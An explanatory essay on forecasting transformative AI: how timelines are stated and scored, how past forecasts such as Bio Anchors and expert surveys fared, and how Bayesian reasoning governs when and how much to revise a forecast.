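# Acting on forecasts of transformative AI that may prove wrong

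## What does it mean for a best guess about AI to be wrong?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows when it will arrive, or whether it will, but a government drafting a law or a student picking a degree has to assume something about the date. Forecasters base their estimates, called timelines, on surveys of researchers, prediction markets, trends in computing power and their own judgement. Some forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others forecast superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all such tasks. Their estimates lie decades apart and keep changing. People who have to act anyway use a best guess, which is the estimate they would pick if they could pick only one.

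### One forecast, several dates

In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, published such a guess about when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by the end of that year. His median date was 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, and gives its range as 2027 to some point after 2050.

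Newspapers treated Kokotajlo's forecast as a single date. The Guardian's story ran in the Irish Examiner under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and The Independent reported that his prediction was now "around 2030", though it added that he was uncertain.

These numbers all describe one probability distribution over dates. The mode is the most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%, so there is a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it. On a symmetrical bell curve, the mode and the median are the same. Kokotajlo's curve is skewed because AI cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed indefinitely. Its late side extends for decades, which makes the median later than the mode. Under this forecast,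 AI will therefore probably not have arrived by its most likely arrival year.

Mixing these measures also causes errors. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027*, their step-by-step scenario of AI overtaking people, in the year they then thought most likely. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that when the forecast moved, several newspapers compared that old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's mode had moved by about a year, from 2027 to 2028, and his median by two or three, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Subtracting the old mode from the new median gives a delay of nearly four years.

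Ord thinks no single number can summarize a curve like this. A clever policymaker who heard the full explanation would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, which Ord considers a better summary than "4 years", since most people hear that as "between 3 and 5". Meteorologists reached a similar view long ago. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes a colleague, Murphy, as saying that leaving uncertainty out of a forecast generally causes "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

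### Why one outcome settles so little

If 2028 ends and no such AI exists, that would hardly count as Kokotajlo's mistake, because he gave that outcome a 73% chance. He also gave some probability to a range of late dates that includes 2070. A single outcome can refute a probability outright only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%.

The outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Kokotajlo gave 27% to arrival by the end of 2028. If a rival had given it 5%, arrival by then would be strong evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast, favouring it by 27 to 5, or more than five to one. Non-arrival would favour the rival's forecast by only 95 to 73, or about 1.3 to one, which is weak evidence against an early date.

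Many outcomes can do what one cannot. A forecaster has good calibration if the events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. If only 40 out of 100 such events occur, bad luck is no longer a believable excuse, provided the events are independent. (AI milestones often are not: one shortage of chips could delay them all.)

Calibration needs a companion measure that also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that weather forecasters had argued for half a century about how to grade themselves, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now carries his name is, in its usual form,

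Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take the two forecasts in University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, 92% for one event and 34% for another. If the first happens and the second does not, the squared errors are 0.0064 and 0.1156, and the score is their average, 0.061.

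Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, each using a single probability for all ten. The first event happens, and seven of the ten happen in total.

| Probability given to every event | Score after the first event | Score after all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The reckless forecaster leads after one event but is last after ten. The 70% forecaster has perfect calibration but could not tell which events would happen; someone who had given 90% to the seven events that happened and 20% to the three that did not would have scored 0.019. The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p, so shading a figure to sound bold or safe worsens the expected score.

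Forecasts of transformative AI are hard to judge because the event will happen only once, if at all. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has a track record on AGI, and that good calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. Forecasters can publish intermediate predictions for others to score, which helps but tests the predicted date of transformative AI only indirectly.

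### Other ways to be wrong

A forecaster can get the date right and still be wrong about much else, so a wrong date may be the least informative error, though it is the one people usually look for.

A best guess about AI can be wrong about the order of events. An exchange on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, compares the AI 2027 scenario with events up to one point in 2026. By the scenario team's own scoring, the speed-up that AI gave to programmers was 17% of what the scenario predicted. Revenue at the leading AI companies was 80% of its predicted level and later exceeded it. Someone who had prepared for the technical change to come before the revenue would have seen the revenue come first.

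A forecast can also be wrong about the mechanism. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) described a weakness in the forecasters' own model. They had used the length of coding task that AI could complete to predict when it would replace a company's programmers, but nobody knew what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would. They added two other measures, the speed-up of programmers and company revenue, and their dates hardly changed. If a predicted date proves right for reasons the model left out, it was right by luck, and the model's next date deserves little trust.

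Three months later the same group found a worse problem, which looks like overconfidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The group concluded that the model was wrong, although events with a 4% chance do happen and METR's estimate was rough. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The group's members now put the chance of top-expert AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, which is higher than Kokotajlo's 27% by the end of that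 year.

Overconfidence in a forecast does harm even before the outcome is known. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, explains this using plans for adapting to climate change. Planners often start with a projection and then devise options that suit the most likely futures. If the projection is too narrow, the list of options will be too, and even a careful choice from it may miss the option they needed.

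Whether a forecast is wrong also depends on what exactly it predicts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Most of that 69-year gap probably reflects wording and the difference between building a machine and putting it to work. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

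A vague target also makes it hard to show that a forecast was wrong. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make this prediction specific enough to test before estimating its probability at around 6%. The problem gets worse as AI nears the threshold. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which looks sharp from the valley but hazy to the hikers walking into it, and mentions a February 2026 Nature article arguing that existing AI already qualifies.

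Finally, a decision can be bad even when the forecast is sound. Ord imagines a mayor who learns of a 20% chance that the volcano next to the town will erupt next year, and who carries on as if it will not, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. There is an 80% chance that the mayor will look wise, but the decision is reckless either way, because the mayor knew the odds and the stakes when making it. A planner could easily make the same mistake with Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve by preparing only for the most likely US presidential term. The curve put 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later, so such a plan would have a 65% chance of being for the wrong period.

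A good forecast can also support different decisions. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept identical probabilities and choose differently, because they value the outcomes differently and have different options.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts, because the people who build and regulate AI may act on it. Moore's Law began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips, but chipmakers then adopted it as a timetable, and Gordon Moore himself came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sarma and colleagues expect AI forecasts to work similarly, with predictions of an early arrival attracting money and talent that may make AI arrive sooner.

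A sound forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments intervene and delay it to 2040. Anyone in that world who had forecast 2030 would look off by ten years, even though the forecast was sound.

Forecasters can allow for the possibility that their warnings change the outcome by stating a condition. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their latest figures. If governments do slow AI down, nobody can score the forecast, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Any forecaster whose prediction fails can also claim that the warning worked. That claim is credible only if the forecaster published the condition beforehand and the intervention left evidence that others can check, such as a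 treaty or a cancelled training run.

### When the probabilities themselves are in dispute

Kokotajlo's 27% differs from a forecast chance of rain because rain forecasters share models and find out the next day whether it rained. Helgeson uses the term deep uncertainty for situations in which decision makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the actions open to them, the results of those actions, or what the results are worth. AI fits this description well. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

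Ord responds by spreading his belief widely. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. Because this is a single distribution, he can still work out which option does best on average. Some of the decision theorists whom Helgeson surveys instead represent belief by a whole set of distributions. An option may then come out best under one and worst under another, with no agreed average to decide between them. Using a set seems more honest where experts disagree about the model itself, but a set wide enough to hold every opinion can never be wrong, and for the same reason it gives a planner very little guidance. Engineers and policy analysts have built methods for choosing without agreed probabilities, which depend less on the forecast.

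### Forecast, scenario, recommendation, plan

Critics often apply the wrong test to a document because they mistake what kind it is. In a forecast, the author assigns probabilities to outcomes, so it makes sense to score them against what happens. A scenario follows one path in detail, and each added detail makes the whole path less likely. A story of ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 35% chance of being right throughout. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the AI 2027 team had given perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in its story end up with. The story had to give the AIs some goals, and any specific choice would have been unlikely. Readers should judge a scenario by whether it is plausible and whether it raises questions they had missed.

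*AI 2027* is an awkward case because it is a scenario, but Kokotajlo and colleagues also called it their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy. Scott Alexander, one of those colleagues, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one that is faster than about four in five possible futures.

They also wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation". A recommendation is about what somebody ought to do, so it isn't wrong just because events turn out differently. *AI 2040*, by the same group, is openly a recommendation. A critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that readers broadly took *AI 2027* as a recommendation anyway, and as a cautionary tale about competition with China. The critic notes that JD Vance, the US vice-president, mentioned having read it.

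A plan specifies who will act, when, with what resources, and what they will do if the assumptions fail, details that a recommendation may omit. A plan based on a poor forecast can still work if it allows for that possibility.

### What responsible revision would require

Forecasters who never change their numbers are ignoring evidence, so revising a forecast is not in itself a mistake. Forecasters can still revise badly, and the errors described so far suggest how to do it well.

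An honest revision of a forecast would give the old and new figures for the same milestone and by the same measure, without switching from a mode to a median. AI Futures Project lists its two main forecasters' medians back to 2018, including entries where Lifland admits he has forgotten exactly why he changed his estimate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* likewise reports raising the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, and warns that these guesses are unstable.

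Revision would also be proportionate to the evidence. One uneventful year should move Kokotajlo's curve a little, and a reliable observation that had less than a 4% chance under the model should move it much more.

When forecasters revise a forecast, they most easily forget that the revision should be useful to people who have already acted on the old one. Someone who hired staff, backed a bill or left a degree because of the old number needs to know whether it changed because the world did or only because the definition did, and which choices depended on the difference. Sarma and colleagues think that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 makes little operational difference to decision makers. That may be right for a government building an institution, but three years matter a great deal to a student who has three years of a doctorate left.

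## How wrong have forecasts of advanced AI been so far?

Since 2020, forecasters have moved most published dates for advanced AI earlier, some by decades. That AI has not arrived, but researchers can now check some of the assumptions behind those dates. They can also check a growing number of smaller predictions, about test scores, revenue and mathematics, whose dates have passed.

### Biological Anchors

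The best-known forecast of transformative AI from the early 2020s is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and how fast the available computation was growing, then calculated when there would be enough.

Nobody knew how much computation would be required, so Cotra took a weighted average of five guesses, mostly based on biology. The more conventional ones started from the computation in a human brain and varied with how far ahead an AI would need to plan, from seconds to years. The strangest counted all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced AI at the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations.

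The supply of effective compute was the product of how much companies would spend, how much computation each dollar would buy, and how much more each operation would achieve with better algorithms. Cotra's median estimate for when there would be enough was 2053.

A 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, re-examines these inputs. It relies on a report card by John Crox, who compared them with data for 2020 to 2025 from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. She also greatly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting them to improve by about 30% a year when they improved by about 200%. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold each year. It grew 10.7-fold, because physical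 computing power alone grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms roughly tripled the effect.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If growth is steady,

years needed = log(total growth required) ÷ log(growth per year)

so a trillionfold increase takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and under 12 at 10.7-fold.

Cotra's mistake about algorithms was reasonable. Her main source had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. She thought a narrow, well-defined test would exaggerate progress, so she assumed a slower rate, which made her estimate less accurate. Later research found that the apparent pace can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other, and that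 some readers would want to adjust it in the opposite direction.

Some critics saw the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned the algorithm figure almost as an aside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that the date was too late in any case, because either the current approach would succeed sooner or researchers would find a better one before 2050. He expected them to find a better one, but so far the current approach has been enough.

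Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043, and when Crox gave it Epoch's figures, the answer became 2030. This supports the method, but 2030 matches only what many forecasters now believe, and if progress stalls, 2053 could still turn out closer. There is stronger evidence that Cotra's model was overconfident, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out why: Cotra entered quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values, so the final answer did not include her uncertainty about them.

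### Surveys and crowds

Katja Grace and colleagues put the same questions to large numbers of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues report that between the two surveys, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

Changing the wording of a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as that year of news did. The two surveys asked the same thing, so wording cannot explain the change between them, but its effect is a good reason not to treat 2047 as the field's settled opinion. The researchers also disagree enormously. Ord notes in a Forethought essay that even their combined forecast has an 80% interval running from years to centuries. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023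 survey as the latest large one, and its respondents had seen none of the results described below.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, moved further. Over about five years, the average forecast for AGI went from roughly 50 years away to roughly five. The passage of time accounts for only about five years of that drop, so the predicted date moved about 40 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues find a similar shift even on questions that require the AI to have robotic skills.

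Forecasts from surveys, prediction sites and compute models have all moved in the same direction, which some people treat as stronger evidence than any one of them alone. The agreement probably deserves less weight than they give it, because the people behind all three were watching the same few AI models and reading one another's forecasts.

### Predictions that have come due

Some forecasts on narrower questions can already be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and for superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting ordinary questions. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it about a 2% chance and the specialists about 9%. At the 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, which AI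 Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists as a gold-medal result.

Cotra is unusual in publishing numerical forecasts each year and grading them afterwards. Her main forecasts are about revenue and METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete.

| Made | Forecast | Cotra's median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, December 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion |
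| January 2026 | The same, December 2026 | $110 billion | On course in July for over $200 billion |
| January 2026 | Longest task AI completes half the time, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About a working week, in November |
| March 2026 | The same | Over 100 hours | About a working week, in November |

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Cotra's forecasts covered OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Wiblin's July projection in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers only the first two, so the total for all three should be even higher. That total would still fall within the range of $60 billion to $300 billion that she had given a 60% chance. She suspects that her earlier miss came partly from a starting figure for 2024 that was too low.

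To measure AI models' time horizons, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them, then gives the models the same tasks. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a curve to each model's success rate against the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve gives a 50% success rate. METR would expect a model with a five-hour horizon to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

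In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40. About ten METR staff, polled informally, gave an average chance of 29% that the horizon would exceed 32 hours. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Less than two months after making the forecast, Cotra abandoned it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

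In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the result is at the top of Cotra's January range and far below her March guess. She had been too cautious in January and perhaps overcorrected in March.

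The measurements are too rough to be sure. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its old set of tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November set includes much longer tasks, so results from the two sets are not strictly comparable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human timings were off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error that size, a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasters know the horizon's growth rate more precisely than its length.

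### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Forecasters' most dramatic underestimates of AI have been in mathematics. In January 2026, Cotra was about 80% confident that, by the end of the year, AI would not be able to write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

On 8 September OpenAI published a proof by one of its internal systems that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the question had been open for roughly 90 years. It carried a $1 million prize. On 6 October the company posted 722 more manuscripts. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for the distribution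 of prime numbers. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed it by the next day with several different checking programs.

Hardly anyone expected the apparent proof of the Riemann Hypothesis involving AI to come so soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that at dinner the night before, someone asked him whether such a proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, said that a week earlier forecasters were still predicting it for 2035.

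One early proof does not show that the forecast was bad, but by mid-November the forecasters had known about Navier–Stokes for two months and had been able to consider the October manuscripts for more than five weeks. Häggström (2026) points out in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that one of these manuscripts dealt with a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. If the forecasters still thought the full proof was nine years away, they were either giving this news very little weight or not revisiting the question often enough.

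### Promises that came too early

Prominent people in AI have often erred the other way. By September 2026 AI Forecast Ledger had settled five public predictions and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
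- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site's 20% success rate is not a reliable guide to forecasters in general, because it comes from only five claims, chosen for being the loudest. The misses also differ a lot in size. Hospitals still employ radiologists five years after Hinton's date. Altman was off by much less, since programmers began handing whole projects to AI agents in December 2025. Anthropic reported by mid-2026 that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, though Amodei's prediction was about code in general.

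Sceptics misjudged the same months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought they would need another decade. Two months later he compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, admits that he was finishing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened just as optimism returned. He also points to an Epoch AI index combining about 40 benchmarks, which rose as fast as ever throughout that autumn even though people had become much gloomier about AI progress.

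### Capability and impact

Many people believe that forecasters underrate what AI will be able to do and overrate how much it will change. The Riemann hypothesis and the radiologists both fit this pattern, but Cotra's forecasts for 2025 had the opposite errors. She expected higher scores than AI achieved on almost every benchmark she considered, and much lower revenue. (The exception was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she made her forecast.)

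Whether a computer can check the work seems to be a better predictor of the direction of error. AI companies train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding attempts that pass an automatic test, which suits proofs and code. Choosing a research question has no such test. METR's November update included some tasks that can't be checked automatically, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

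People who extrapolate from tasks that are easy to check to ordinary jobs can go badly wrong. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Those projected in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times longer than either company's figure. Part of the gap exists because the companies' tasks are messier than METR's. METR may have measured its own tasks correctly, but its measurements are a poor guide to everyday work at an AI company.

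Experts can know about this difference and still misjudge its size. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought it plausible that AI would reach a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he concluded that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no great leap. He later decided he had underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI to handle tasks of this kind about four times longer than METR's, but in March 2026 he wrote for Redwood Research that the ratio was around 20 and that he thought well over 100 was possible.

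Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue, which is also a kind of economic impact. This can be consistent with the poor results on real work, because a company will pay a lot for a tool that does part of a programmer's job long before the tool can replace the programmer. Someone who forecasts "economic impact" as a single quantity could easily be too low on sales and too high on job losses. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 also somewhat overestimated how much the public would come to care about AI.

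### What short questions show about long ones

Forecasters do well on questions that resolve soon and often. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, described in EconoTimes's *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), covered about a million settled questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas. AI systems now do at least as well as the best human forecasters on such questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks the next task is to find out how quickly that skill fades on less conventional questions.

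Accuracy is likely to fall at longer range in AGI forecasts, because a mistake about a growth rate compounds. Cotra's estimate of growth in effective compute was too low by a factor of about three per year. After one year, the forecast would be off by a factor of three, which is hardly worse than the possible error in METR's time horizons, and a critic might have dismissed it as noise. After ten years at the same rates, it would be off by a factor of more than 50,000. A forecaster could therefore do well on one-year questions while holding a belief that makes their long-range date wrong by decades.

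Short-term forecasting questions also don't clarify what counts as AGI. AI's success at the Mathematical Olympiad showed that forecasters had underestimated progress in mathematics, but it didn't show how much more progress AI would need before it could run a company.

The record of AGI forecasts also cannot show whether forecasters tend to predict AGI too early or too late, because until AGI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be proven wrong. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 old predictions and found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Any predicted date that has already passed was too early, but a prediction of 2060 cannot yet be counted as wrong, however poor the reasoning behind it. Counting only settled predictions would therefore make forecasters look too early even if most of them were too late. Revisions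 since 2020 suggest that many were too late, but the revised forecasts are untested too.

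## When is changing a forecast justified, and by how much?

We can judge a revised forecast before the outcome is known by checking whether the change fits what the forecaster believed beforehand and what they have learned since. Probability theory gives fairly exact answers, provided the forecaster was considering the right possibilities from the start.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI progress is in a fast phase and a 60% chance that it is in a slow one. She thinks a weak year, meaning one with few notable advances, has a 30% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 60% chance if it is slow. Then she sees a weak year.

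Beforehand, the chance of fast progress and a weak year together was 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The chance of slow progress and a weak year was 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Only these two combinations are still possible, so

new probability of fast progress = 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.36) = 25%

This calculation applies Bayes' rule. How much she changes her forecast depends on the ratio of 0.6 to 0.3. A weak year was twice as likely under slow progress as under fast progress, so the odds against fast progress double from 3:2 to 3:1. If she had thought a weak year equally likely either way, she should not have changed her forecast, however disappointing the year felt.

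A second weak year, if it was independent of the first, would take her to about 14%.

The rule is easy to abuse when the forecaster estimates those two probabilities after the event. Someone attached to a forecast of fast progress can always decide in hindsight that they would have expected a weak year. Writing the probabilities down in advance makes this harder.

### Today's belief is an average of tomorrow's

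The same forecaster can work out what she would have believed after a strong year. The chance of fast progress and a strong year was 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the chance of slow progress and a strong year was 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so she would have gone up to about 54%. Before the year began, she thought a weak year had a 48% chance and a strong one 52%. Her expected future belief was therefore

0.48 × 25% + 0.52 × 54% = 40%

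which is exactly where she started. This always happens. Multiplying the chance of each kind of year by the belief it would lead to gives the chance of fast progress together with that kind of year (0.12 and 0.28 here), and these must add up to the original probability. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If she expected to be at 50% next year on average, she would already have reason to be at 50% now.

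A person's probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule in a 2023 essay to people who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. If someone puts the probability at 1% today, there should be at most a 50% chance that they will ever reach 2%. A higher chance would pull the average of their future probabilities above 1%, because no probability can go below zero to compensate. By the same argument, there should be at most a 10% chance that they will ever reach 10%.

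Carlsmith suspected that many people break this rule because they react to AI only once they can see it. Writing when GPT-4 was new, he imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6 would be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it was, and at 10% if it wasn't, so their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But while GPT-6 is still only an idea, they might guess that seeing a scary smart model would raise their estimate to just 20%, and so report 18% overall. When the model arrives, they jump to 50%, although it is no more impressive than they had predicted.

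The rule assumes that one's future self will be better informed, which is not always true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a woman eating spaghetti who knows that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate. That gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating spaghetti. Carlsmith makes a similar exception for a nervous flyer who knows that she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane. But on AI, he trusts his future self more than his present one because his future self will have more data. A forecaster who expects her view to shift only because she will be caught up in the next wave of excitement should not adjust for it in advance.

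### Steady drift can be rational

The averaging rule fixes only the average of one's future beliefs, so a good forecaster's revisions can be predictable in direction. For example, a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall, as Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. Many people wrongly take the rule to mean that revisions should be unpredictable. Yudkowsky, for instance, has written that a better Bayesian watches others slowly update in predictable directions while living "a random epistemic walk".

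In January 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Lewis supposes that good news for Macron would raise such a forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. Someone who thinks Macron will probably win should expect mostly good news, and if good news is twice as likely as bad, the two possible forecasts average 60%. So the forecaster can think a rise is more likely than a fall and still have no reason to change the forecast yet.

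Questions about whether something will happen by a certain date produce even steadier drift. Take an event with a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, meaning that however long people have already waited, the risk of it happening in the next moment is the same. The chance that it happens within t years is

1 − e^(−0.1t)

which reaches 50% after 6.9 years. Because the hazard rate never changes, the median is always 6.9 years away. Meanwhile, the chance of arrival by any fixed date shrinks as the time left runs out.

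| Uneventful years so far | Years until the median date | Chance of arrival by the end of the original ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 63% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 6 | 6.9 | 33% |
| 9 | 6.9 | 10% |

This forecaster has not made a mistake, though critics could easily mock them for pushing the date back every year. At the start, there was a 26% chance that the event would happen within three years, which would have raised the forecast from 63% to 100%, and a 74% chance that it would not, which lowers the forecast to 50%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 63%.

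A rational forecaster's date can even recede faster than the years pass if they are unsure of the hazard rate. Suppose they think it equally likely to be 20% or 2% a year, which puts their median nine years away. After three years without transformative AI, the probability of the higher rate falls to about 37%, and the median is now 14 years away. The forecast date has moved eight years later in three years, with no new evidence except that transformative AI has not arrived.

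Uneventful years cannot explain why AGI forecasts have moved earlier. A shift as large as the one on Metaculus suggests either that the news was very surprising or that the original forecast was poor. Skew could explain part of the shift. Lewis points out that when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its average will usually move gradually earlier, towards the most likely date, as evidence comes in, and only occasionally move much later.

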